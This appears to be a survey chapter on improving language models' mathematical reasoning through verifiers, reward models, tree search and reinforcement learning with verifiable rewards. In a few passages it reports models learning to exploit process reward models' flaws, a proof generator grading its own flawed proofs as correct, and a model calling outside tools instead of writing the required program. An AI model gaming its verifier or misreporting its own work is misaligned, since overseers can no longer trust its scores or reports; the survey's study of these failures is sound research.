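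Lightman and colleagues tested the model on 500 MATH problems kept out of its training data, with 1,860 solutions per problem, and on 234 questions from recent exams and contests, with 100 solutions each. Accuracy is in percent.

| Selection method | MATH | Recent exams and contests |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.6 | 61.3 |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4 | 63.8 |
| Process reward model | 78.2 | 72.9 |

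On the recent tests, the outcome model did worse than voting in calculus, chemistry and physics, and scored higher overall only because it beat voting in competition mathematics.

The two reward models had different training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained small verifiers on identical solutions, using labels from the large process model instead of from humans. The verifiers trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. But a program graded the selected solutions by their final answers, so the experiment shows that step scores help find right answers but gives less evidence about whether the selected solutions would pass as proofs.

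Human step labels are expensive, and researchers soon automated them. *PRO-Step* (2026) gives Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM as examples. To label a step, a model completes the solution from that point many times, and a program records how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight completions do, the step might get a score of 0.75. Like final-answer labels, these scores can miss mistakes, because a completion can reach the right answer even when the step is wrong. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), process reward models typically fail to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and they do worse than language models prompted to criticise each step.

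### Solutions that fool the verifier

Best-of-n selection picks the solution with the highest score, which may be a wrong one whose errors the verifier misses. Suppose a verifier accepts every right solution and 1 percent of wrong ones. If a model solves a problem in 40 percent of 1,000 samples, the verifier accepts 400 right solutions and 6 wrong ones. If the model solves it only once in 1,000 samples, the verifier accepts one right solution and about ten wrong ones. The verifier is therefore reliable on easy problems but not on hard ones, where many samples are most needed.

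In Cobbe and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose up to 400 samples per problem and then fell, which they attribute to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Voting among the highest-scoring solutions reduced this problem somewhat, and worked best with the top 3 to 5 of 100 samples, or about the top 30 of 3,200. Better verifiers can select from more samples before accuracy falls, and the process reward model's advantage over voting was still growing at 1,860 samples. Training a model to maximise a verifier's score favours high-scoring solutions even more strongly than selecting among samples, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on process rewards can learn to exploit the verifier's flaws without reasoning any better.

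Weighted voting combines scores with votes by adding up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer. If three solutions that each score 0.3 end in 42, and two that score 0.8 and 0.7 end in 45, then 45 wins with a total of 1.5 against 0.9. In *Pause and Reflect*, Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) report 82.3 percent accuracy on GSM8K with plain voting and 87.4 percent with weighted voting. Their system can also decline to answer if the winner's share of the total score is too low. It declined fewer than 5 percent of the problems and reached 90.1 percent accuracy on the rest. Declining doesn't solve more problems, but it reduces the number of wrong answers that the system presents as reliable.

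### A verifier for proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier to grade whole proofs written in ordinary language, without a reference solution. The verifier lists the faults it finds and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its argument is sound but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematicians first graded a sample of model-written proofs of contest problems. The verifier's training reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the mathematician's.

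Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 gets full marks even if the faults it lists don't exist. The researchers therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. When they multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, the average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of scoring accuracy. The meta-verifier itself produced these ratings, so they may overstate the improvement.

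The verifier then supplied the reward for training a proof generator. The generator also had to grade its own proof, and about a quarter of its reward depended on how well it did so, so it received a higher reward for reporting an error than for denying one. Without this training, the generator tended to grade its proofs as correct even when the verifier could easily find errors.

As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. A program collected several reports on each proof and had the meta-verifier check every reported fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no faults in any report, the proof received 1. This procedure replaced human graders entirely in the last two rounds of training.

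For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, writing a report each time. It keeps the 64 best proofs, selects eight reports on each, preferably ones that list faults, and writes a revised proof for each report selected. It repeats this up to 16 times, or until a proof passes all 64 checks. If a single check misses a fault 80 percent of the time and the checks are independent, the chance that all 64 miss it is less than one in a million. But repeating the check doesn't help with a fault that the verifier never detects.

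Human experts graded the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The problems were public before the model's release, so some of the solutions may have been in its training data. Even so, it scored far higher than the reasoning models that Petrov and colleagues tested in spring 2025. These results come from trained proof writing, trained checking and thousands of attempts per problem, which a prompt alone could not provide.

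Revising a pool of solutions can also spread mistakes if the bad solutions aren't filtered out. In a programming experiment in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly read its earlier attempts and wrote new ones. In a few attempts, it tried to call outside tools instead of writing the required program, and this became more common with each round. Scoring the attempts and keeping only the better half limited the problem.

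## Searching over partial derivations

Voting and best-of-n selection compare complete solutions, which wastes computation if most chains go wrong in their first step. A search program compares unfinished solutions, drops the poor ones early, and spends its remaining computation on the others. Saparov and He suggested search as a remedy for poor proof planning. It has worked well on puzzles in which a model can distinguish a promising start from a hopeless one, but that distinction is much harder to make in ordinary mathematical writing.

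### The parts of a search

Any search over partial derivations has four parts. A state consists of the problem and the steps taken so far. A generator proposes next steps, and an evaluator estimates how promising each one is. A search rule determines which state to extend next and when to abandon one.

A small example comes from ProofWriter, a collection of computer-generated logic problems in simple English. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (Opedal, Re and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer version. In the short version, blue things are furry, nice things are furry, things that are both nice and furry are cold, and cold things are quiet. If Gary is nice, then Gary is smart. The facts are that Gary is nice and Bob is cold, and the goal is to prove that Gary is quiet.

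At the start, the generator could propose that Gary is furry, that Gary is smart or that Bob is quiet. All three follow from the facts, but only the first leads to the goal, so a good evaluator would rank it highest. If the search started with "Gary is smart", nothing further would follow, and it would backtrack to another option.

An ordinary chain of thought is a search with one branch and no backtracking. The model generates only one candidate for each step, no evaluator judges it, and it stays in the text whether or not it helps. Self-consistency samples many such chains from the same prompt and compares only their final answers.

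### One inference at a time

*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) describes a program that builds a derivation by calling a language model twice per step. The selection call gives the model the question and all the facts, and the model scores each available sentence by how likely it is to come next. The program copies out the top-scoring sentences, such as "nice things are furry" and "Gary is nice". The inference call gives the model only these sentences, and the model writes what follows from them, here "Gary is furry". The program adds this to the facts, repeats the cycle a fixed number of times and takes the last inference as the answer.

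This design prevents two common faults. The model can't select a premise that isn't in the list, so it can't invent a link as InstructGPT did when it ran out of facts in one of Saparov and He's problems. It also can't choose a conclusion to suit the question, because it doesn't see the question when it draws an inference.

On ten logic tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 58.75 percent with this method and 41.32 percent with chain-of-thought prompting. A model 40 times as large reached 44.03 percent with chain-of-thought prompting. Without reasoning steps, the small model scored 2.94 percent, mostly because the test required the exact words of the answer. When it could choose from a list of options, still without reasoning steps, it scored 57.31 percent.

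Selection-Inference still follows a single path. A useless inference does little direct harm, since the facts needed for the right one remain available, but it uses up one of a fixed number of steps. Creswell and colleagues found that the first selections in a long problem were the hardest to get right, which they attributed to the need for planning.

In a second paper, *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) added an evaluator and beam search. The evaluator is a language model trained on partial derivations to predict whether the latest step is correct. A step counts as correct only if it is valid and lies on the shortest path to the answer, so the evaluator learns to reject misleading steps as well as invalid ones. Beam search keeps a fixed number of derivations, generates several next steps for each, scores the results and keeps the best for the next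 round.

Beam search raised accuracy on one-step ProofWriter problems only from 98.3 to 99.4 percent, but on five-step problems it raised accuracy from 38.4 to 63.4 percent. An evaluator trained on school science questions did almost as well on the five-step problems (61.7 percent), so it had apparently learned something about relevance that wasn't specific to one dataset. Both systems used models trained on correct derivations, so these results don't show how much search would help a model that is only prompted.

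### Working backward from the goal

Forward search can derive any number of true statements that have nothing to do with the goal. Backward chaining avoids them by starting from the goal and looking for statements that would be enough to prove it. *LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) combined this old method with PaLM 540B, using only prompts.

To prove that Gary is quiet, the program first asks the model whether any of the given facts proves it. None does, so it asks for rules that conclude something is quiet and finds that cold things are quiet. The new goal is to prove that Gary is cold, which requires showing that Gary is both nice and furry. "Gary is nice" is a given fact, so the program only has to prove that Gary is furry.

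Two rules end in "furry". If the program tries the one about blue things first, it has to prove that Gary is blue. No fact or rule supports that, so it goes back and tries the rule about nice things, which completes the proof. It never checks whether Gary is smart or Bob is quiet.

The language model does four small jobs: comparing a goal with the facts, finding rules whose conclusions match the goal, splitting a rule's conditions into new goals, and checking whether a "not" reverses the result. An ordinary program does everything else. It runs a depth-first search, tries shorter rules first because they usually have fewer conditions, and stops at a set depth.

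Kazemi and colleagues tested LAMBADA on the fictional version of PrOntoQA, the dataset on which Saparov and He had found that language models planned poorly. On five-hop problems, LAMBADA's accuracy was 37 percent higher in relative terms than that of chain-of-thought prompting with the same model, and more than double that of Selection-Inference. An external search procedure can therefore improve a prompted model's results on problems where such models had planned poorly.

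LAMBADA also produced better proofs, most of which were correct. When Kazemi and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had reached the right answer on five-step ProofWriter problems, only 28 percent were correct proofs. In 48 percent, the model had invented facts or rules, often as a shortcut to the answer.

Kazemi and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, giving the model exemplars whose proofs run backward from the goal. The model's verdicts were about as accurate as with forward chains, but its proofs were much worse. The order of the steps evidently mattered less than having a program to track the open goals and return to them. This is consistent with Saparov and He's failed attempt to teach depth-first search through exemplars.

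LAMBADA also shows that forward steps can waste many model calls. When Selection-Inference missed a proof on five-step ProofWriter problems, it had repeated at least one of its five inferences in 71 percent of cases. LAMBADA needed about a twelfth as many model calls on problems of this depth. It still needed many more than a single chain, and Kazemi and colleagues did not test whether voting with the same number of calls would have worked as well.

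Backward chaining is harder to use in mathematics. LAMBADA assumes that every rule fits in the prompt and that each proof uses only modus ponens. A mathematician who wants to prove an inequality has no short list of theorems whose conclusions match it, and may need to invent a quantity that appears in neither the assumptions nor the goal.

### Tree of Thoughts and the Game of 24

In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 as both generator and evaluator. They call each step a "thought", and its size depends on the task. Their main test was the Game of 24, in which a player uses +, −, × and ÷ to make 24 from four numbers, using each number exactly once.

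For the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, a thought is one operation on two of the remaining numbers, so every solution has three thoughts. The model is first prompted to propose several possible first operations.

| First operation | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |

The model doesn't have this last column, so a second prompt has it label each set of remaining numbers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It can try a few quick combinations, or rule out numbers that are too small to reach 24, such as 1, 2 and 3. Because a single label could be wrong, the program collects three for each set, then keeps the five most promising sets.

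The cycle then repeats. From 4, 4 and 10, the model might propose 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves 8 and 10 and can't make 24, or 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6. In the last round, 4 × 6 = 24, so the full solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

Yao and colleagues tested 100 fairly hard puzzles.

| Method | Puzzles solved, percent |
|---|---|
| One answer without steps | 7.3 |
| One chain of thought | 4.0 |
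| Vote over 100 chains | 9.0 |
| At least one of 100 chains is right | 49 |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one state per round | 45 |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five states per round | 74 |

About 60 percent of the single chains could no longer reach a solution after the first operation. A chain that begins "4 + 9" has failed within three words, though its arithmetic is correct. This is a misleading step in Saparov and He's sense, and later steps cannot repair it even if they are correct.

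Keeping only one state per round raised the success rate from 4 to 45 percent. Much of the benefit therefore came from comparing several candidate steps before choosing one, and the rest came from keeping alternatives open.

The search is expensive. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that it visits about 70 states per puzzle and makes four model calls for each. Yao and colleagues report that it wrote about 5,500 tokens per puzzle, compared with 6,700 for 100 chains, which makes this a rare comparison at nearly equal output. The search cost more money, $0.74 against $0.47, presumably because the model has to read a prompt again at every call. (The published count of prompt tokens is too small to explain the difference and may be a misprint.)

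Search would probably still beat sampling on this game at equal cost, because the extra money would buy fewer than 60 more chains, which are unlikely to raise sampling's success rate from 49 percent to 74. The comparison is also fair to sampling, since it counts a puzzle as solved if any chain is right. That standard would be too generous for most mathematics, but it is reasonable here because a simple program can check whether an expression equals 24.

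However, the game is easy to search. There are six pairs of numbers and at most six results for each pair, so a player has at most 36 first moves and at most 3,888 ways to play all three rounds. An ordinary program could try them all almost instantly.

Yao and colleagues also combined GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 to see whether generating or evaluating proposals mattered more. The search solved 64 percent of the puzzles with GPT-4 as generator and GPT-3.5 as evaluator, compared with 31 percent when the roles were reversed. Generating good proposals was the main bottleneck in this game.

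The evaluator caused more trouble on small crosswords. The program used depth-first search and abandoned a grid when GPT-4 judged that some remaining clue had no possible answer. It solved 4 of 20 puzzles (20 percent), whereas single chains solved about 1 percent. But GPT-4 sometimes rejected a correct grid because it mistook a rare word, such as "agend", for a misspelling. Without this pruning, the search found the right grid for four puzzles, including three it had missed before, but filled in fewer correct words overall.

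### Monte Carlo tree search

Tree of Thoughts uses simple rules to choose which branches to explore, and *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) notes that such rules can be inefficient in large trees. Monte Carlo tree search, made famous by the Go program AlphaGo, uses the results of earlier attempts to decide where to search next. Each round has four stages.

1. Starting from the problem, the program moves down the tree by choosing the most attractive step at each fork.
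2. When it reaches a state that it hasn't fully explored, it adds a new step.
3. It plays the attempt out to the end. In mathematics, this can mean letting the model write the rest of the solution.
4. It grades the result and updates the record of every step on the path.

In the first stage, a common rule is to choose the step with the highest value of

w/n + c √(ln N / n),

where *n* is the number of times the program has tried this step, *w* is the number of those attempts that succeeded, *N* is the number of times it has visited the fork, and *c* sets how much it explores. The first term favours steps that have worked well. The second favours steps with few trials, and shrinks as the trials accumulate.

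Suppose the program has visited a fork 12 times, trying step A ten times with six successes and step B twice with one. With *c* = 1.41, A's value is 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30 and B's is 0.50 + 1.57 = 2.07. The program tries B next, despite its lower success rate, because two trials give only a rough estimate of that rate.

This method doesn't need an evaluator for unfinished solutions, because complete attempts supply the scores. This helps small models, which judge partial solutions poorly, according to *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026). The paper describes rStar, a 2024 system that gives unfinished solutions a reward of zero and rewards finished ones only if a second model agrees. The second model receives the first part of the solution and completes it independently.

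Its successor, rStar-Math (2025), combined the search with training, as *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes. Each step contained an explanation in words and Python code, and rStar-Math ran the code and used the result to filter out bad steps. The search supplied step-by-step solutions for training two models, one to write steps and one, a variant of the process reward model, to judge which steps were better. The improved models then searched again and produced better training data. This cycle ran four times on 747,000 problems.

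The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.0 percent on MATH, higher than OpenAI's o1-preview. It also solved 53.3 percent of the problems on AIME, a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which would place it among the top 20 percent of high-school students who compete.

These scores don't isolate the value of search, because four rounds of training also changed the model, and the code checks removed many errors. They also measure final answers, not proofs. The approach doesn't always work. DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search while developing R1 and abandoned it.

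### A* and the cost still to come

Monte Carlo tree search learns by trial and error which steps are promising. A*, a path-finding algorithm from 1968, instead scores each statement it has derived by adding the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost. At each step, it continues from the statement with the lowest total.

In Gary's problem, the distance so far is the depth of the proof up to that statement. Here are the totals if the estimate is perfect.

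| Statement | Cost so far | Cost to go | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gary is nice | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Gary is furry | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gary is cold | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gary is quiet | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Gary is smart | 1 | No route to the goal | Infinite |
| Bob is cold | 0 | No route to the goal | Infinite |

The search processes the first four rows in order. It also derives "Gary is smart" when it processes "Gary is nice", but it derives nothing further from that statement. If the estimate is zero for every statement, A* becomes Dijkstra's algorithm, which explores all shallow statements before deeper ones and so spends time on statements about Bob.

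A* finds the shortest proof if its estimate of the remaining distance to the goal is never too high. A common way to get such an estimate is to solve an easier version of the problem. Opedal and colleagues do this by treating each condition of a rule as sufficient by itself. The rule that things that are both nice and furry are cold then makes anything nice cold, without a proof that it is furry. The estimated distance from "Gary is nice" to the goal is therefore 2, one less than the true distance.

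They used A* to train two small Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, to write out a search as text. The models first imitated the steps of A* on thousands of problems and then practised with reinforcement learning. No outside program guides the search at test time. Opedal and colleagues compared a plain reward, which is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise, with rewards that also favour efficiency. Under the A*-based reward, a correct proof earns

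2^(1 − x/x*),

where *x* is the sum of the totals for all the statements that the model built on, and *x** is the same sum for A*. Matching A* earns 1, and doubling its sum earns 0.5.

Before training, both models scored close to zero on ProofWriter problems whose shortest proof was at least three steps deep. After training, the larger one, a Llama model, wrote a correct proof for up to 93.5 percent of them. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model, reached 79.6 percent. But the Llama model had trained on 9,207 problems of the same kind, while DeepSeek-V3.2 had only ten examples in its prompt and a limit of 2,048 tokens. The result shows what specialised training can teach a small model, but it is weak evidence of which model reasons better in general.

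The plain reward gave the highest accuracy on ProofWriter. The A*-based and step-counting rewards produced proofs with fewer unnecessary steps, but somewhat more of those proofs failed.

The trade-off between accuracy and efficiency was sharper on new DeepRD problems with lookaheads of 5 to 10 and four to eight branches. Models that imitated A* with a perfect estimate succeeded less often, but their successful proofs were efficient. Models that imitated Dijkstra's algorithm explored many dead ends but were the most accurate of those trained by imitation alone, and the larger one beat DeepSeek-V3.2.

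A likely reason is that an efficient record of a search leaves out the hardest part, finding out which branch is right. To reproduce the record, the model has to work out up to ten steps ahead before it writes anything. A record of Dijkstra's algorithm doesn't require this, since each line follows from earlier ones and the dead ends are written out. Reinforcement learning brought no improvement when it started from the smaller model that had imitated the perfect estimate on DeepRD.

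### Why ordinary mathematical text is hard to search

The rules of the Game of 24 determine what counts as a step, but a step in an English proof could be one equation, a sentence or a whole lemma. Yao and colleagues advise making steps small enough for the model to generate varied alternatives, but large enough for it to evaluate whether each is likely to lead to a solution. A single token is usually too small to evaluate. Complete solutions are easier to evaluate, but searching over them is the same as best-of-n selection.

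Because the branching factor in mathematics is unlimited, the generator may also never propose the auxiliary function or construction that a proof needs, so the evaluator can't choose it. Some proposals differ only in wording. "Since *n* is even, *n* = 2*k*" and "Write *n* = 2*k*, as *n* is even" are the same step, yet a program that compares text would explore both. Yao and colleagues reduce this duplication by asking the model for a list of options in one call, which works best when each option is short.

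The evaluator's mistakes compound just as errors in a chain do. If it wrongly rejects 10 percent of good steps and only one route leads to a proof, that route has about a 12 percent chance of surviving 20 independent judgements. A more lenient evaluator rejects fewer good steps but leaves more dead ends to explore.

In *MDToC*, Ta, Oates and colleagues (2025) argue that models can't score free-text thoughts reliably because the criteria are too vague. Their system asks the model to check only whether each calculation is correct, then takes a vote over the finished solutions. With GPT-4-Turbo, it solved 85 percent of the same set of Game of 24 puzzles. Checking calculations catches slips but doesn't show whether a step is useful, since "4 + 9 = 13" is correct but makes the puzzle unsolvable. Formal languages such as Lean define what counts as a step, but a valid step may still not help complete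 the proof.

Few studies test whether search on mathematical text is worth the extra computation. Yao and colleagues estimate that Tree of Thoughts can generate 5 to 100 times as many tokens as a single chain. On 100 GSM8K problems, a simple version raised GPT-4's accuracy from 86 to 90 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. This version sampled five strategies and then five solutions, so a vote over ten ordinary chains would have been a natural comparison, but Yao and colleagues did not report one.

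## Training models to explore and check within one chain

A model can also search within a single chain, without an outside program, by writing out one approach, checking it, and trying another if the first fails. The failed attempt stays in the model's input, so the next attempt can use it. Saparov and He tried to elicit this behaviour with exemplars that showed a depth-first search, but accuracy hardly changed. Reinforcement learning later produced the behaviour in large models without using worked examples of searching in that stage of training.

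### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs a large collection of questions with known answers, but nobody has to write solutions or label steps. The model samples several chains for each question, and a program gives each chain a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the successful chains more likely, and the cycle repeats.

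Training also has to determine how strongly each chain changes the model, since a right answer is more informative about a chain if the model usually gets the question wrong. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs less computation and which DeepSeek later used for R1. GRPO compares each chain with the others sampled for the same question. If the rewards in a group of G chains are r₁, …, r_G, chain *i* has the "advantage"

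Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of chains with a positive advantage and lowers that of chains with a negative one.

Suppose the model samples eight chains and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right chain has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong chain has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

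| Right chains out of 8 | Advantage of a right chain | Advantage of a wrong chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

In the first row, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, and programs usually add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) A problem that the model never solves or always solves therefore gives no signal about how to solve it.

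Problems that the model rarely solves are nearly as unhelpful. DeepSeek used 16 chains per question. With that many, a problem that the model solves once in 100 attempts has a 15 percent chance of producing at least one right chain, and one that it solves once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6 percent chance. Lambert notes that developers often run GRPO with many more samples per question than they use for other methods, because a chain's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others for the same question.

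Two further terms keep the weights from changing too quickly. Let ρ be the probability of a chain under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. GRPO maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A, where "clip" limits ρ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, for example, raising the probability of a right chain by more than 20 percent does not increase this quantity further. A small penalty also helps keep the model close to a reference copy of itself.

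All the tokens in a chain share the same advantage. If a chain tries a wrong approach, backtracks and then reaches the right answer, training reinforces the whole chain, including the wrong approach and the backtracking. A model can therefore learn to backtrack even when its rewards depend only on final answers.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models built on the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and had been trained only to predict text. The first, R1-Zero, was trained by reinforcement learning on questions from mathematics, programming and logic, without first imitating written solutions. A program rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

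R1-Zero's prompt was a template that told the model to reason first and then answer, much like Kojima and colleagues' instruction. The template stayed the same throughout training, so the experiment separates the effect of the prompt from that of the changed weights. The model solved 15.6 percent of problems on the 2024 AIME at the start of training and 77.9 percent at the end. A vote over several chains raised the final figure to 86.7 percent. The model had no calculator or other tools, and no outside program guided its steps.

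AIME 2024 took place before DeepSeek finished collecting its training text, so the base model may have been trained on some of the problems. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions word for word, but acknowledges that paraphrases could have remained. The finished R1 solved 75 percent of the 2025 AIME, which took place after its release, so memorisation can't explain most of its skill.

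The chains grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens during training, although length itself was not rewarded. Words that often signal checking or a change of direction, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

Some of this growth may be due to a change at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length of a chain from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. They report that both accuracy and length jumped at that point. The surge in "wait" came at about the same time, so it may partly reflect the higher limit.

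Counting such words is also weak evidence of whether the checking works. In the paper's best-known example, the model works on the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares both sides twice, gets an equation containing x⁴, and breaks off with "Wait, wait" and a remark about an "aha moment". The published excerpt then begins the same squaring again. The rise in accuracy and the use of longer chains on harder problems are better evidence that longer chains help. On 366 problems from contests held in 2024, R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

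On the same problems, R1 solved 61.8 percent with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-4o solved 24.7 percent with 711. A vote over 16 GPT-4o chains used more tokens in total than R1 but barely improved the score. The researchers attribute this to the fact that separate samples can't build on one another, whereas a model can return to an earlier mistake within a long chain. However, R1 and GPT-4o are different models. Votes over chains from DeepSeek-V3 would have been a fairer test, because it shares R1's base model but lacks its long reasoning, and it solved 39.2 percent of AIME 2024 to GPT-4o's 9.3 percent.

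R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To build the second model, R1, the researchers first trained on thousands of more readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with further imitation. Training on the readable examples initially lowered the AIME 2024 score from 77.9 to 59.0 percent, but the finished R1 reached 79.8 percent. The added stages therefore improved R1's writing and general usefulness much more than its mathematics.

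Exemplars consistently made R1 worse. The researchers advise users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format.

### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards and tree search

DeepSeek's researchers also tried process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search. They report three difficulties with process rewards. In general reasoning, a single step is hard to define. The correctness of an intermediate step is also hard to judge, since automatic labels can be unreliable and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. Models also learn to exploit a process reward model's flaws, so it needs repeated retraining. The researchers still found process reward models useful for ranking finished solutions, as Lightman and colleagues had.

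DeepSeek's tree search split each answer into parts, used a trained value model to guide the choice of the next part, and trained both the value model and the model writing the answers on the results. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, so the researchers limited how many the search could explore, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model also did not improve with each round as AlphaGo's had, because judging partly written solutions proved too difficult.

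The researchers say these failures don't show that either approach is unworkable. DeepSeek's later proof system, DeepSeekMath-V2, relied on a learned verifier that the company kept retraining as the proofs improved. R1's success shows that large gains on problems with checkable answers don't require step rewards or an outside search. A proof has no final answer for a program to compare, so R1's simple reward could not have trained proof writing directly.

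Model size mattered as well. In early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME, and their longer chains became repetitive. A later run on Qwen2-Math-7B did better, scoring 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for the version trained to follow instructions.

### Does training add new ability?

R1-Zero's gains may have come from new ways of reasoning learned in training, or only from more frequent use of reasoning that the base model already produced occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* samples is right.

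One study used six collections of mathematics problems to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The measure was pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. The trained models scored higher with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them on every collection as *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva collection, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 samples. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

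*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that the crossover happens because training pushes success rates towards the extremes. For example, a base model might solve one problem in 30 percent of attempts and another in 2 percent. After training, it might solve the first in 95 percent of attempts and never solve the second.

| Samples per problem | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
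|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 48% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 50% |

The trained model is three times as accurate on a single attempt, yet it has lost a problem that the base model could solve.

Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, so Yue and colleagues read the chains behind right answers to problems that the models solved less than 5 percent of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were five of six and four of six, respectively. Guessing evidently doesn't explain the crossover on GSM8K, but six AIME problems are too few to rule it out for harder mathematics.

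The researchers also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's chains, and found that these chains resembled the ones the base model was already most likely to write. That test used only two problems. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient at finding correct solutions but does not extend its abilities beyond those of the base model.

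Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's chains, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's chains stayed well ahead of its base model at every number of samples. This fits DeepSeek's finding that a 32-billion-parameter model reached 72.6 percent on AIME 2024 by imitating R1, but only 47.0 percent through its own reinforcement learning.

Later papers mostly accept that pass@k can fall at high *k*, but disagree about what this means. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the fall to continued training on problems the model can already solve, which would lower overall pass@k even if the model also gained new abilities. The researchers tracked individual problems through training and found that some the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, including some from a held-out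 benchmark, while other problems stopped being solvable. When they restricted training updates to problems the model had initially failed, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

The base model may already have been able to solve some of those newly solvable problems. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row, so sampling the base model again would also produce a few new successes. The rise in the total score is stronger evidence, because chance gains and losses on individual problems should roughly cancel out.

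*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses occur on problems the base model rarely solves. Training can settle on a common wrong approach before sampling a rare right one, as the figures for 16 samples suggest. The paper's remedy protects the rare solutions but doesn't discover new ones.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can extend a model's reasoning ability beyond that of its base model. This is plausible, because practice on easier problems can raise the success rate on a harder one until it begins to earn rewards. The question was still open in October 2026, when *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argued that every gain on a single attempt comes with a drop in pass@k. However, it also cites an earlier study in which prolonged training kept the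 model ahead of its base.

The dispute depends partly on what counts as a new ability. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in 100,000 to nine in ten, the base model could already produce the solution, but nobody would have found it by ordinary sampling. Yue and colleagues' results are good evidence that much of the improvement in small and medium-sized models comes from producing existing solutions more often. Yue and colleagues didn't test R1-Zero or any model of its size, and their results leave open whether longer training would change the outcome.

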